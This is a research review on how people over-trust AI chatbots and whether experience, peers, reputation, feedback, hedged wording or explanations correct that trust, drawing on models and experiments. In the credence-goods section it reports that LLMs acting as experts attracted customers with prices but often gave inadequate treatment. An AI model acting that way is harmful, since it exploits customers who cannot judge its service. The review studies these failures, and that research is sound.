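Gans models tasks as points along a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between them. The true answers vary along the line like a random walk, so the estimates are good near these points and poor in the middle of a long gap. Users can't see where these points are.

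He compares this to a bridge with short spans of 2 metres and more dangerous long spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span under her feet is 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In the full model, where the known points fall at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

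The value of using the AI on a task is:

Value = 1 − expected squared error ÷ q

Not using it is worth zero. The parameter q represents the user's tolerance for error, which is high when little is at stake or answers are easy to verify. If λ is the density of known points, the expected squared error over all tasks is 1/(3λ). A "blind" user, who has to decide whether to adopt the AI without knowing how reliable it is on any particular task, adopts it if:

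q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Someone who reasoned from the average gap would expect half as much error and would adopt too readily.

Gans's model assumes that the blind user knows the AI's true average error but not where the errors are, so she doesn't overrate the AI on average. The threshold therefore shows what a user who knows the average error would do, but it can't show that users come to know it.

The assumption makes a large difference. Suppose λ is 1 and q is 0.2. The average squared error is then a third and using the AI is worth −0.67 per task, so Gans's blind user refuses it. If she could see only a fifth of the error, the AI would seem to be worth +0.67 per task, and she would adopt it. Because of the inspection paradox, she meets more errors than the average gap suggests, which would help to correct her if she could see them but only harms her more if she can't.

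Gans also considers a perfectly informed user who knows in advance how uncertain the AI's answer is on each task. She uses the AI only where the expected error is within her tolerance, so she can benefit even from an AI that a blind user should refuse. This is a strong argument for correction through selective use, because someone who abandons an unreliable chatbot also loses its good answers.

Users would have to learn for themselves where the AI is reliable. Gans finds that this is slow even for sophisticated users when tasks vary in many ways or reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Unseen errors would probably make it even harder, because a user who notices no errors in a subject can't tell whether the AI made none or she missed them.

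The unevenness in this model remains even as AI improves. Doubling the density of known points halves the average error, but the gap around a typical task is still twice the average gap. Gans suggests that this is why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve. The result depends on his assumption that the known points fall at random, so a developer that deliberately filled the longest gaps would do better.

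### Learning from other users

Learning from other people might make up for the errors a user misses. Biswas (2026) explores this in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* with an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many people who follow simple rules. In most runs, 400 agents each face 100 tasks. On each task, an agent can work alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the answer and verify it. An agent usually chooses the option that seems best given its drawbacks and the agent's current trust in the AI.

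In Biswas's model, an agent that verifies an answer learns its true quality, while one that accepts it unchecked gets a weaker signal that makes the AI look better than it is. The simulation can show what would follow if real users learned accurately only by checking, but it can't be evidence that they do, because Biswas builds that assumption into the model.

When the AI was poor, agents ended with an average trust of 0.497 if they observed its quality by verifying and 0.534 if they did not, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap is smaller than the assumption suggests, presumably because even unchecked answers carry some information about quality in this model. The gap would probably be much wider if agents counted every unchecked answer as correct, as the first user in the worked example does.

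Task difficulty and AI quality had the largest effects on overreliance. Biswas measures overreliance by how often agents accept answers unchecked and how wrong those answers are, with partly wrong answers counting half. As tasks became harder, the measure rose from about 0.02 to 0.38. It includes wrong answers that were reasonable to accept, as well as those the agent should have rejected. For example, an agent who rightly accepts every answer unchecked from an AI that is correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10% scores 0.15. Biswas therefore also reports regret, which is how much worse an agent does than one who knows the AI's true reliability.

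When agents learned from each other's experiences, their levels of trust moved closer together, but the average hardly changed. Overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 whether their network was random or dominated by a few well-connected agents. Biswas also proves that a simple form of averaging between neighbours leaves average trust unchanged when everyone's opinion carries equal weight overall. If most users miss the same errors, sharing their experiences will therefore lead them to agree on an estimate that is too high.

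Opinions had more effect when agents adopted them directly from influential agents. When the best-connected agents began as the most sceptical, average trust fell from 0.530 to 0.455 and overreliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272. This is like a respected colleague warning the office about a chatbot. But influential agents who began with high trust raised the average to 0.549 in the same way. The mechanism spreads influential agents' opinions whether or not they are right.

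The most damaging influence in the model was social proof, where seeing others accept answers unchecked makes doing the same more attractive, even if nobody's opinion of the AI changes. As Biswas increased its strength from zero to the maximum tested, the share of tasks on which agents verified answers fell from 29% to 0.2%, and overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. A simplified version of the model can tip suddenly, but in the full simulation the decline was smooth. Biswas expects that in practice checking would fade gradually, which would make it harder to notice.

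Biswas then tested remedies in a setting with a poor AI, hard tasks and moderate social proof, where agents verified only 4% of the time. Making other people's checking highly visible raised verification to nearly 100% and cut regret from 0.22 to 0.07, although weaker versions produced only a partial recovery. Making checks easier raised verification to just 12% and did not reduce regret. In the worked example, by contrast, a sufficiently easy check would keep the user checking, but she works alone and feels no pressure from colleagues. A separate analysis by Biswas found that the effort of checking affected overreliance more than any other factor when tasks were hard and the AI was poor. Easier checks may therefore matter more than the test of remedies suggests.

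Biswas did not fit the model to data on real users and kept the AI's quality and the network fixed. The directions of these effects are hypotheses to test, and the percentages are not forecasts.

### Reputation when quality stays hidden

Reputation is another way one customer's bad experience can protect the next, and economists have studied how well it works for credence goods. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that researchers use "credence goods" for two kinds of purchase. With the first, buyers see whether the purchase helped them but not whether they needed it. With the second, they can't observe what they received or how much good it did. The traveller's insurance policy is close to the first kind, and a summary of a study the reader will never open is close to the second.

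Poor service can survive in such markets for a long time. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In another study, more than half of the repairs that mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary. Dentists and mechanics depend on their reputations, but this evidently does not prevent a lot of bad advice.

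In theory, prices alone can keep sellers honest if, among other conditions, sellers are liable for inadequate service or buyers can verify which service they received. Dulleck and colleagues tested these ideas in a laboratory market with 936 participants. They varied whether sellers were liable, whether buyers could verify the service, whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether sellers competed. Liability was crucial to how well the market worked, while verifiability had at most a minor effect. Letting sellers build reputations had little influence. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient when sellers were free to provide inadequate service.

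Buyers in this experiment could see whether the seller had solved their problem, but reputation still had little influence. This is discouraging for cases where buyers see less. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their market with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on experience goods, whose quality buyers discover after purchase. In those experiments, reputation improved efficiency. Chatbot answers that users can easily test, such as spreadsheet formulas, are more like experience goods.

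The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because sellers in these markets can gain by cheating, whereas a chatbot's dosing errors are usually not meant to sell more medicine. The experiments are better evidence of how well buyers can discipline a seller than of how often a chatbot will be wrong.

Experts may also have little incentive to invest in their abilities when buyers can't assess their service, because those buyers have less power to discipline them (Erlei and Meub, 2024, *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*). In the paper's online experiments, experts diagnosed customers' problems over 25 rounds. More able experts were right 75% of the time and less able ones 50%. After ten rounds, experts could pay for an algorithmic aid that raised accuracy to as much as 90%. When experts could build a reputation, the more able ones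 were much less likely to pay for it. The evidence suggests that those who declined the aid gave up accuracy to protect their reputation, because they believed customers would take using it as a sign of low ability.

Reputation can also do harm in theory. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, summarise a model by Ely and Välimäki in which bad experts always recommend the more serious treatment. Good experts try so hard not to resemble them that mutually beneficial business disappears. Hu and Lei's own model suggests that monitoring what experts tell clients generally doesn't help the clients when the experts set the prices. That result matters less for chatbots, which rarely charge more for one answer than for another.

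Some evidence on reputation is more favourable. Erlei and Meub cite an experiment by Tracy, Schniter and Zíka in which reputation improved the market even though experts' diagnoses were uncertain. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved outcomes for customers, while letting them diagnose their own problem did not. But if hardly any of a chatbot's users notice its errors, its ratings will mostly reflect other things, such as speed and tone.

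Erlei's own experiments put language models in the role of the expert. Without a liability rule, people were generally less willing to approach a language model than a human expert. They avoided it without having seen it fail, so wariness can limit use even when errors stay hidden. But their wariness did not match the models' quality. In one version, customers could verify the treatment they received, and the models had data from earlier dealings between humans. These models set more attractive prices and drew in more customers, but often gave them inadequate treatment. Customers dealt with an expert only once, so those who were badly served could not switch to another.

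## Experiments on whether people revise their view of a tool

Five years after Davis published TAM, he and Jeffrey Kottemann tested whether people who adopt a tool they wrongly believe in would change their minds with experience (*User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness*, 1994). The tool was what-if analysis, in which a planner enters a trial decision and a computer works out the likely consequences.

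In the first experiment, people planned production with and without what-if analysis. They did not perform significantly better with the analysis, but they generally believed it had helped.

Experience does little to correct such a belief. When two methods work about equally well, chance partly determines which one does better on a given occasion, so a single bad result is weak evidence against the tool. But the planners also had no good reason to think the tool helped.

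Davis and Kottemann attributed the belief to an illusion of control, in which people who try out alternatives feel they have more influence over the result than they do. In *Computer-Assisted Decision Making* (1994), Kottemann, Davis and Remus likewise found that what-if analysis made people more confident but did not improve their planning. Someone who rewords a question to a chatbot three times and picks the answer she likes best may get the same illusion of control from the effort.

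The second experiment gave students a decision rule, a formula for making the planning decisions, that would have cut costs greatly if they had followed it. Feedback changed the students' beliefs, but correction failed at the last step because they did not change what they used. The illusion of control may be part of the reason, since a formula leaves a planner with little to do.

These experiments simulated factory planning with a what-if tool whose calculations were correct. The planners misjudged how much the tool helped them, but a chatbot's user can also be wrong about whether its answers are true.

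### Advice from an assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied the second kind of mistake. They wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, half of them about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. In a trial run, people got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

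Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. The advisor was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers instructed it to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer they had chosen, and they warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct.

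In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The researchers counted how many participants switched to the assistant's answer, to see whether a bad record made people less willing to rely on it.

The first two experiments each had about 125 students. Those in the first learned the correct answer after each conversation, and those in the second did not. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and no longer included the assistant that was right half the time.

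| Share who adopted the assistant's answer in the last conversation | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, without feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, students relied on an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four about as much as on one that had been right every time. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is not statistically significant. The two assistants differed in reliability about as much as any two can, so a user who gets no feedback would probably find it very hard to tell a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time from one that is wrong 15% of the time.

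The percentages are lower in the third experiment because the last conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), rather than one the student was unsure of, as in the first two experiments. In that conversation, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Nearly half of the students who received no feedback gave up their correct answer, even though the assistant had never been right.

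In the third experiment, feedback cut reliance on the always-wrong assistant from 48% to 21% after only four conversations. This is good evidence that people correct themselves when they learn of errors promptly and from a source they believe.

However, the correction was incomplete when students were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, 61% adopted the assistant's answer when it disagreed with theirs. About 40% would have switched by chance if they had ignored the assistant, and a student who had concluded that it was always wrong would have taken its disagreement as a sign that she was right. The same students gave it 2.5 out of 7 for how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. As with the students who kept ignoring Davis and Kottemann's formula, their opinion had changed more than their behaviour.

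In the third experiment, feedback also raised reliance on the good assistant, from 38% to 67%, and this harmed students in the last conversation. The assistant had been right in every earlier one, but this time it argued for a falsehood, and two thirds of the students gave up a correct answer. Their trust was reasonable given its record, but they failed to distinguish its false claim from its earlier correct ones.

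### Resisting an error without blaming the assistant

The students who received no feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, which were about questions they felt sure of, the assistant persuaded them 81% of the time when it correctly disagreed with them and 48% of the time when it wrongly disagreed. Although they rejected about half of the false arguments, they relied on the assistant in the last conversation just as much as students who had heard only true arguments.

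Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, they noticed errors without revising their view of the assistant. But their caution was reasonable. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so a student who trusted the assistant less every time it contradicted a firm belief would often have done so when the assistant was right.

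Students' opinions of the assistant did shift a little. After the second experiment, they rated how often it had said something incorrect on a scale from 1 to 7. The always-right assistant scored 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0. In the first experiment, which included feedback, the scores were 3.0 and 5.6. The equation for the perceived share of correct answers leaves out vague doubts. These students seem to have had such doubts about all the assistants, including the one that had given them no reason for doubt in its first four conversations.

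Jones and colleagues had expected people to learn more than this without feedback, because earlier research on human advice found that they can. In a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people guessed the dates of historical events with an adviser's help. Even someone who doesn't know exactly when the US constitution was signed can tell that an adviser who says 1450 is wrong. But when a question has only two possible answers, people can't see how far off the adviser is, and a fluent argument can make a silly answer sound plausible.

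Pescetelli and Yeung found that people without feedback also learn about an adviser by trusting one who confidently agrees with them. This works if their own opinions are mostly right. Jones and colleagues prevented it by choosing questions so that each participant had answered half of them wrong, and by having the assistant agree with half of the participant's answers. A nurse who asks a chatbot about nursing knows far more about the subject than these students knew about the physics of falling objects, so she could probably judge the chatbot better from the answers she already knows.

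### How people treated human advisers

The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers. The researchers recruited American adults online and paired some of them with another participant, who had to argue for an assigned answer, while others talked to GPT-5. Everyone seeking advice received feedback, and the advisers had been right either every time or half the time.

When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of people adopted a language model's answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser. But a model's record affected people's choices more than a human's did. In the last conversation, 90% sided with a model that had always been right and 55% with one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the shares were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

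Jones and colleagues suggest that people may punish a machine's errors more than a person's because they expect machines to behave consistently, so past errors seem a better guide to future ones. Another possible explanation is that people had little trust in the human advisers to begin with. These advisers were ordinary participants who often had to defend answers they had rejected themselves, and 35% of the time they used a false statement to support a true answer (one explained that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity"). We therefore can't infer from this comparison how a patient would weigh a chatbot against a doctor.

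Reliance on the model began high, so it had more room to fall than to rise. Among people whose model was right half the time, it fell from 74% at the first disagreement to 55% at the last. Like the first-time shoppers whom Gefen and colleagues studied, these participants trusted the model before they had any experience of it. Their trust then fell only because someone told them when the model was wrong.

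### Errors that everyone can see

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants could compare each diagram with the sketch it was supposed to match, and afterwards they saw a summary of how often the tool had erred, so the detection rate was effectively 100%.

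Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. They received $0.50 if the tool drew the right diagram from their own description. For each task, the computer picked a random price, and participants who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. People do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, because a lower bid can lose them a good deal without reducing the price they pay.

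The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Both drops were statistically significant, so people who saw more errors wanted the tool less, which must happen for adoption to correct itself.

With a $0.50 reward, someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had seen, and who cared only about her average winnings, would bid $0.45 after one error, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. Her bids would therefore differ by $0.20 between the one-error and five-error groups. Actual bids fell by $0.06, less than a third of that amount.

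Participants were also too cautious by this standard, especially when the tool was good. After watching it succeed nine times out of ten, they bid as if it would succeed a little over half the time. This looks more like the underestimation produced by the hot stove effect than like overtrust. But the benchmark is rough. A low bid may reflect dislike of risk, and because participants had to write the descriptions themselves, it may also reflect doubts about their own writing or reluctance to do the work.

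It is less clear why these people were wary when the participants in the adviser experiments were so trusting. Money may be one reason, since the diagram-makers lost a few cents if they bid poorly, whereas the students lost nothing if they answered a physics question wrong. Another possible reason is that the diagram tool did not talk. In the third adviser experiment, a message that only stated the assistant's answer persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for a conversation.

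Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. They expected errors on the simplest diagrams to put people off more than errors on complicated ones, because a tool that fails at something easy seems unpredictable. The average bids, $0.23 and $0.25, did not differ significantly. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word but passes a law exam may therefore lose no more users than one that fails only at hard tasks.

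Yet errors on easy tasks did slightly lower people's ratings of how useful AI is to them, by 0.09 points on a scale adapted from UTAUT's measure of expected performance. Acceptance models treat such ratings as a main cause of use, but the lower ratings did not change how much people bid. Davis and Kottemann's students likewise changed their beliefs without changing what they used.

### Medical answers that look right

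Few people can tell when a medical answer leaves out a treatment, whereas a box missing from a diagram is easy to see. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, an online service where doctors reply. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

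In one of the experiments, 96 people with no medical expertise each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the AI's high-accuracy answers to be valid, compared with 87% of its low-accuracy answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. On a five-point scale, they rated the low-accuracy answers 4.06 for trustworthiness and the doctors' answers 3.85, but the difference was not significant. They were about equally inclined to follow the advice in all three types of answer.

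Physicians doubted one of the two sets of AI answers more than the other, but lay readers' acceptance rates for the two sets differed by only eight percentage points. A patient who accepts nearly nine in ten of the doubtful answers will notice few errors, and so has little chance to correct their view of the tool.

The study is weaker evidence that bad AI advice rivals a doctor's, because an answer could be labeled "low accuracy" without being wrong, for example if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth approved it. The physicians also seem to have been harsher when they knew that AI had written an answer. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally accurate. The doctors' replies were also short and sometimes garbled, and readers found them harder to understand than the AI's.

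Readers were also only imagining themselves as patients, and they saw each answer once, with no chance to ask a follow-up question or find out what happened. GPT-3 is several generations old. Newer models make fewer errors, but that doesn't mean lay people have become any better at spotting the ones that remain. *But it sounded confident*, a later study of inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot, suggests that whether people spot errors depends on the case. Its participants were very sceptical of the bad advice in some scenarios and largely agreed with it in others. Several said they would trust a clinician over a chatbot, and this general caution could protect people even from errors they can't see.

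### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Programmers should be among the users best able to correct themselves, because they can run the code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

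Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. When it ended, after many hours of use, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The developers saw many of the AI's failures and still misjudged its overall effect, so unseen errors in the code are not the obvious explanation. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and three quarters of them said they read every line it wrote. One wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he discarded the result and solved it himself.

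The developers could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Einhorn and Hogarth's hiring manager has the same difficulty. The developers were otherwise good judges of time, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the time they took. A user can therefore notice most of a tool's errors and still misjudge its usefulness, if judging usefulness requires a comparison she never gets to make.

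Becker and colleagues point out that the developers were free to work without AI whenever they liked, so they could have avoided the slowdown if they had recognised it. The researchers think overoptimism may have led the developers to overuse AI. But 69% kept using the main tool, a code editor called Cursor, after the study, and the researchers doubt that misjudged speed was the only reason. Some developers found work with AI less tiring, and any who knowingly accepted slower work for that reason had no mistake to correct.

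The trial's result applies only to the tools of February to June 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial of newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people who expected the most from AI did not take part. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

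If METR is right, the developers' belief that AI saved them time went from false to roughly true within about a year because the tools improved, while the developers' view stayed the same. Anyone who looked only at their use over that period would have seen steady enthusiasm and could easily have taken it as proof that the tools had saved time all along.

### From one session to months of use

The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers, or at least had physicians' opinions of them, and could decide at random who received feedback. This let Jones and colleagues show that feedback caused the difference in reliance. A survey that finds heavy users to be more trusting can't establish why they are more trusting.

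But the experiments exposed people to errors, and told them about those errors, at a rate that no ordinary user encounters. The always-wrong assistant made four errors in four conversations, all in one session. Suppose someone asks a chatbot five questions a day and it gets 5% of them wrong. She gets a wrong answer about every four days, and if she notices a quarter of these, she notices one about every two weeks. Each error she notices comes after about 80 answers that seemed fine, so it may change her view of the chatbot much less than the errors in the experiments changed the students' views.

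She would also have more errors to learn from than a participant in any of the adviser experiments could, because she would notice about a dozen over six months. If several of them concerned, say, train times, she could learn to look those up elsewhere. But longer use doesn't raise the share of errors she notices, so she is more likely to learn where the chatbot fails visibly than how often it fails overall.

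Jones and colleagues told participants the right answer either after every conversation or never. Most users get something in between, such as a hint from a colleague or a tax bill that arrives ten months later and could have several causes. The experiments don't show how much reliance would fall if people learned the truth about one answer in ten, or learned it late. Jones and colleagues also forbade participants to look anything up, which kept the comparison clean but removed the simplest way for a suspicious user to catch an error.

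The students may have been careless because they weren't rewarded for accuracy. People might well check more when their own health or money is at stake. But higher stakes may only partly help, since the developers in METR's study were professionals working on projects they cared about and they still misjudged the tool.

Longer experiments would answer some of these questions, but METR's second trial shows how hard they are to run once people depend on a tool. The tool also changes over months. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues reached their fourth experiment, so they had to switch to GPT-5. An ordinary user whose model is replaced may not realise that the errors she remembers came from the old one.

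## Experiments on matching trust to a chatbot's reliability

Researchers have tried to reduce overreliance on chatbots with hedged answers, explanations, links, warnings and training. A remedy that only lowers users' confidence can correct trust that is too high, but to catch errors, users also need discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a user who is 90% confident in every answer from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but she still accepts every error because she trusts the wrong answers as much as the right ones.

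### Why calibrated trust is not enough

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, work out how confident someone should be before trusting an answer. She should accept it if:

confidence > s ÷ (g + s)

Here g is what she gains by accepting a right answer instead of rejecting it, and s is what she saves by rejecting a wrong answer instead of accepting it. If s is nine times g, as it might be for a drug dose, the threshold is 90%. The user who is 90% confident in everything accepts every answer if s is less than nine times g. If s is greater, she rejects every answer and loses nine right ones for each error she avoids. Calibration lets her choose the better of these two policies, but she needs discrimination to accept some answers and reject others.

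Lee and See made a similar point earlier about automation. Besides calibration, they discuss resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with a machine's capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts an excellent controller and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is how closely trust follows a machine's particular functions or changes in its performance over time. A user whose trust is specific might rely on a chatbot's spreadsheet formulas but not on its legal citations. Discrimination is specificity at the level of a single answer. This is hard for a chatbot's user because a chatbot can be right about one medicine and wrong about the next in the same reply, whereas a pilot can learn an autopilot's few modes one by one.

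Experiments measure calibration and discrimination separately. For calibration error, researchers group answers by how confident people were in them and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

Calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers × |average confidence − share correct|)

Calibration error is zero both for the user who is 90% confident in everything and for someone who gives every right answer 100% and every wrong answer 0%. A less useful judge can even get a better score. Subramani and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time and a judge who gives each right answer 75% confidence and each wrong one 25%. Her ratings would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet her calibration error is 0.25, while a judge who gives every answer 50% scores zero.

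When people state their confidence, researchers can measure discrimination with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When people only accept or reject answers, researchers compare the share of right answers they accept with the share of wrong answers they accept. If a remedy lowers both shares equally, people have become more cautious but no better at spotting errors.

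Acceptance rates don't show how people reached their decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on false answers from AI advisers of the kind companies and hospitals offer, and separates scepticism, verification and reliance. A sceptical user recognises that an answer may need checking. She may then try to verify it, successfully or not, and the result may change what she does. Nearly every study in the review measures reliance, and few measure the earlier steps. One exception recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot into which researchers had planted false information. Those who relied on it too much sometimes hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway, so making them more hesitant would have achieved little by itself.

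To help a user tell right answers from wrong ones, a remedy has to give her information that differs between the two. If she can't check the answer herself, this information has to come from outside her own knowledge, such as from a document or tests of the chatbot on questions with known answers.

### Stated confidence and hedged wording

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers. These contain some information about whether the answer it chooses is right, but the wording of the answer usually hides it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches readers. Each of 301 Americans saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small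 version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the default explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The researchers had picked questions across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People might overestimate accuracy less on the easier questions they often ask. But the choice of questions is less likely to explain why readers had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' probabilities did this much better on the same questions.

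In a second experiment, the answers began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the explanations varied in length. More certain wording and longer explanations made readers more confident, but the longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty).

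The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's probabilities. To simulate a chatbot that hedges when it should, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the probabilities. Calibration and discrimination were both better in these cases than with the default explanations. This is good evidence that hedged wording can help people who can't check an answer, since readers needed no knowledge of the subject to use it. But nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative, and people may respond differently after months of seeing "I am not sure".

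The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, even when the wording matched the model's probabilities. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The hedged wording helped them see which answers to doubt, but they did not know better ones. A patient who reads that a chatbot is unsure about a dose can ask a pharmacist, and most of the benefit of the hedge comes from asking.

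The remedy also depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A reader who trusts their confidence will therefore be most misled on hard questions, which are often the ones she is least able to judge.

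To better estimate whether a model's output is right, Subramani and colleagues trained a small program on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing. Across six models, this reduced calibration error on multiple-choice questions from 0.17 to 0.07. On their scale of how useful the estimates are for deciding what to trust, where 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.83. For summaries of scientific papers, it rose from 0.66 to 0.78, but simpler methods that did not use activations had already reached 0.77. This small advantage is discouraging because summaries are among the hardest outputs for readers to check. The program also depends on outside information, since it must be trained on many outputs that somebody has already marked as right or wrong.

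### Explanations

An explanation might help people judge an answer they couldn't have worked out themselves, because following an argument is usually easier than finding one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this by asking high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the problems were too hard for the participants. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

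The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Another saw explanations arguing that the answers were right, and a third saw arguments for and against. The fourth saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before it answers, and the fifth saw a summary of the trace.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The AI's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

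| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
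| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Some differences in Kim and colleagues' experiment are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a trial run, so participants tended to find the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones.

In both experiments, an ordinary explanation made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The difference between how often people accepted right and wrong answers was just as large with the reasoning trace as with arguments for and against, mainly because the trace led people to accept more right answers. The figures therefore don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only arguments for and against genuinely help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Arguments for and against led people to accept the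 fewest wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

The arguments against an answer came from a second model and may have included objections that readers would not have thought of. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, 47% of judgements were correct with the answer alone, compared with 57% with arguments for and against and 59% with the reasoning trace. Even the higher figures are not much better than chance. People who said they knew the solution did worse with arguments for and against (62% correct) than with the answer alone (80%). These groups were small, but an unfounded objection could well lead someone to abandon a correct judgement.

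People also overestimate how much they learn from an explanation. Lee and See observe that operators tend to trust a machine when they understand how it works and its method seems suited to the job. A chatbot's explanation seems to provide this understanding, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, many took its explanations as more or less faithful accounts of how it worked. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, while those who found it unhelpful accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

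An explanation can also discourage checking. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study said they would ask a follow-up question 71% of the time when they saw a right answer with no explanation or sources. With an explanation, this fell to 28%, and the fall was similar for wrong answers.

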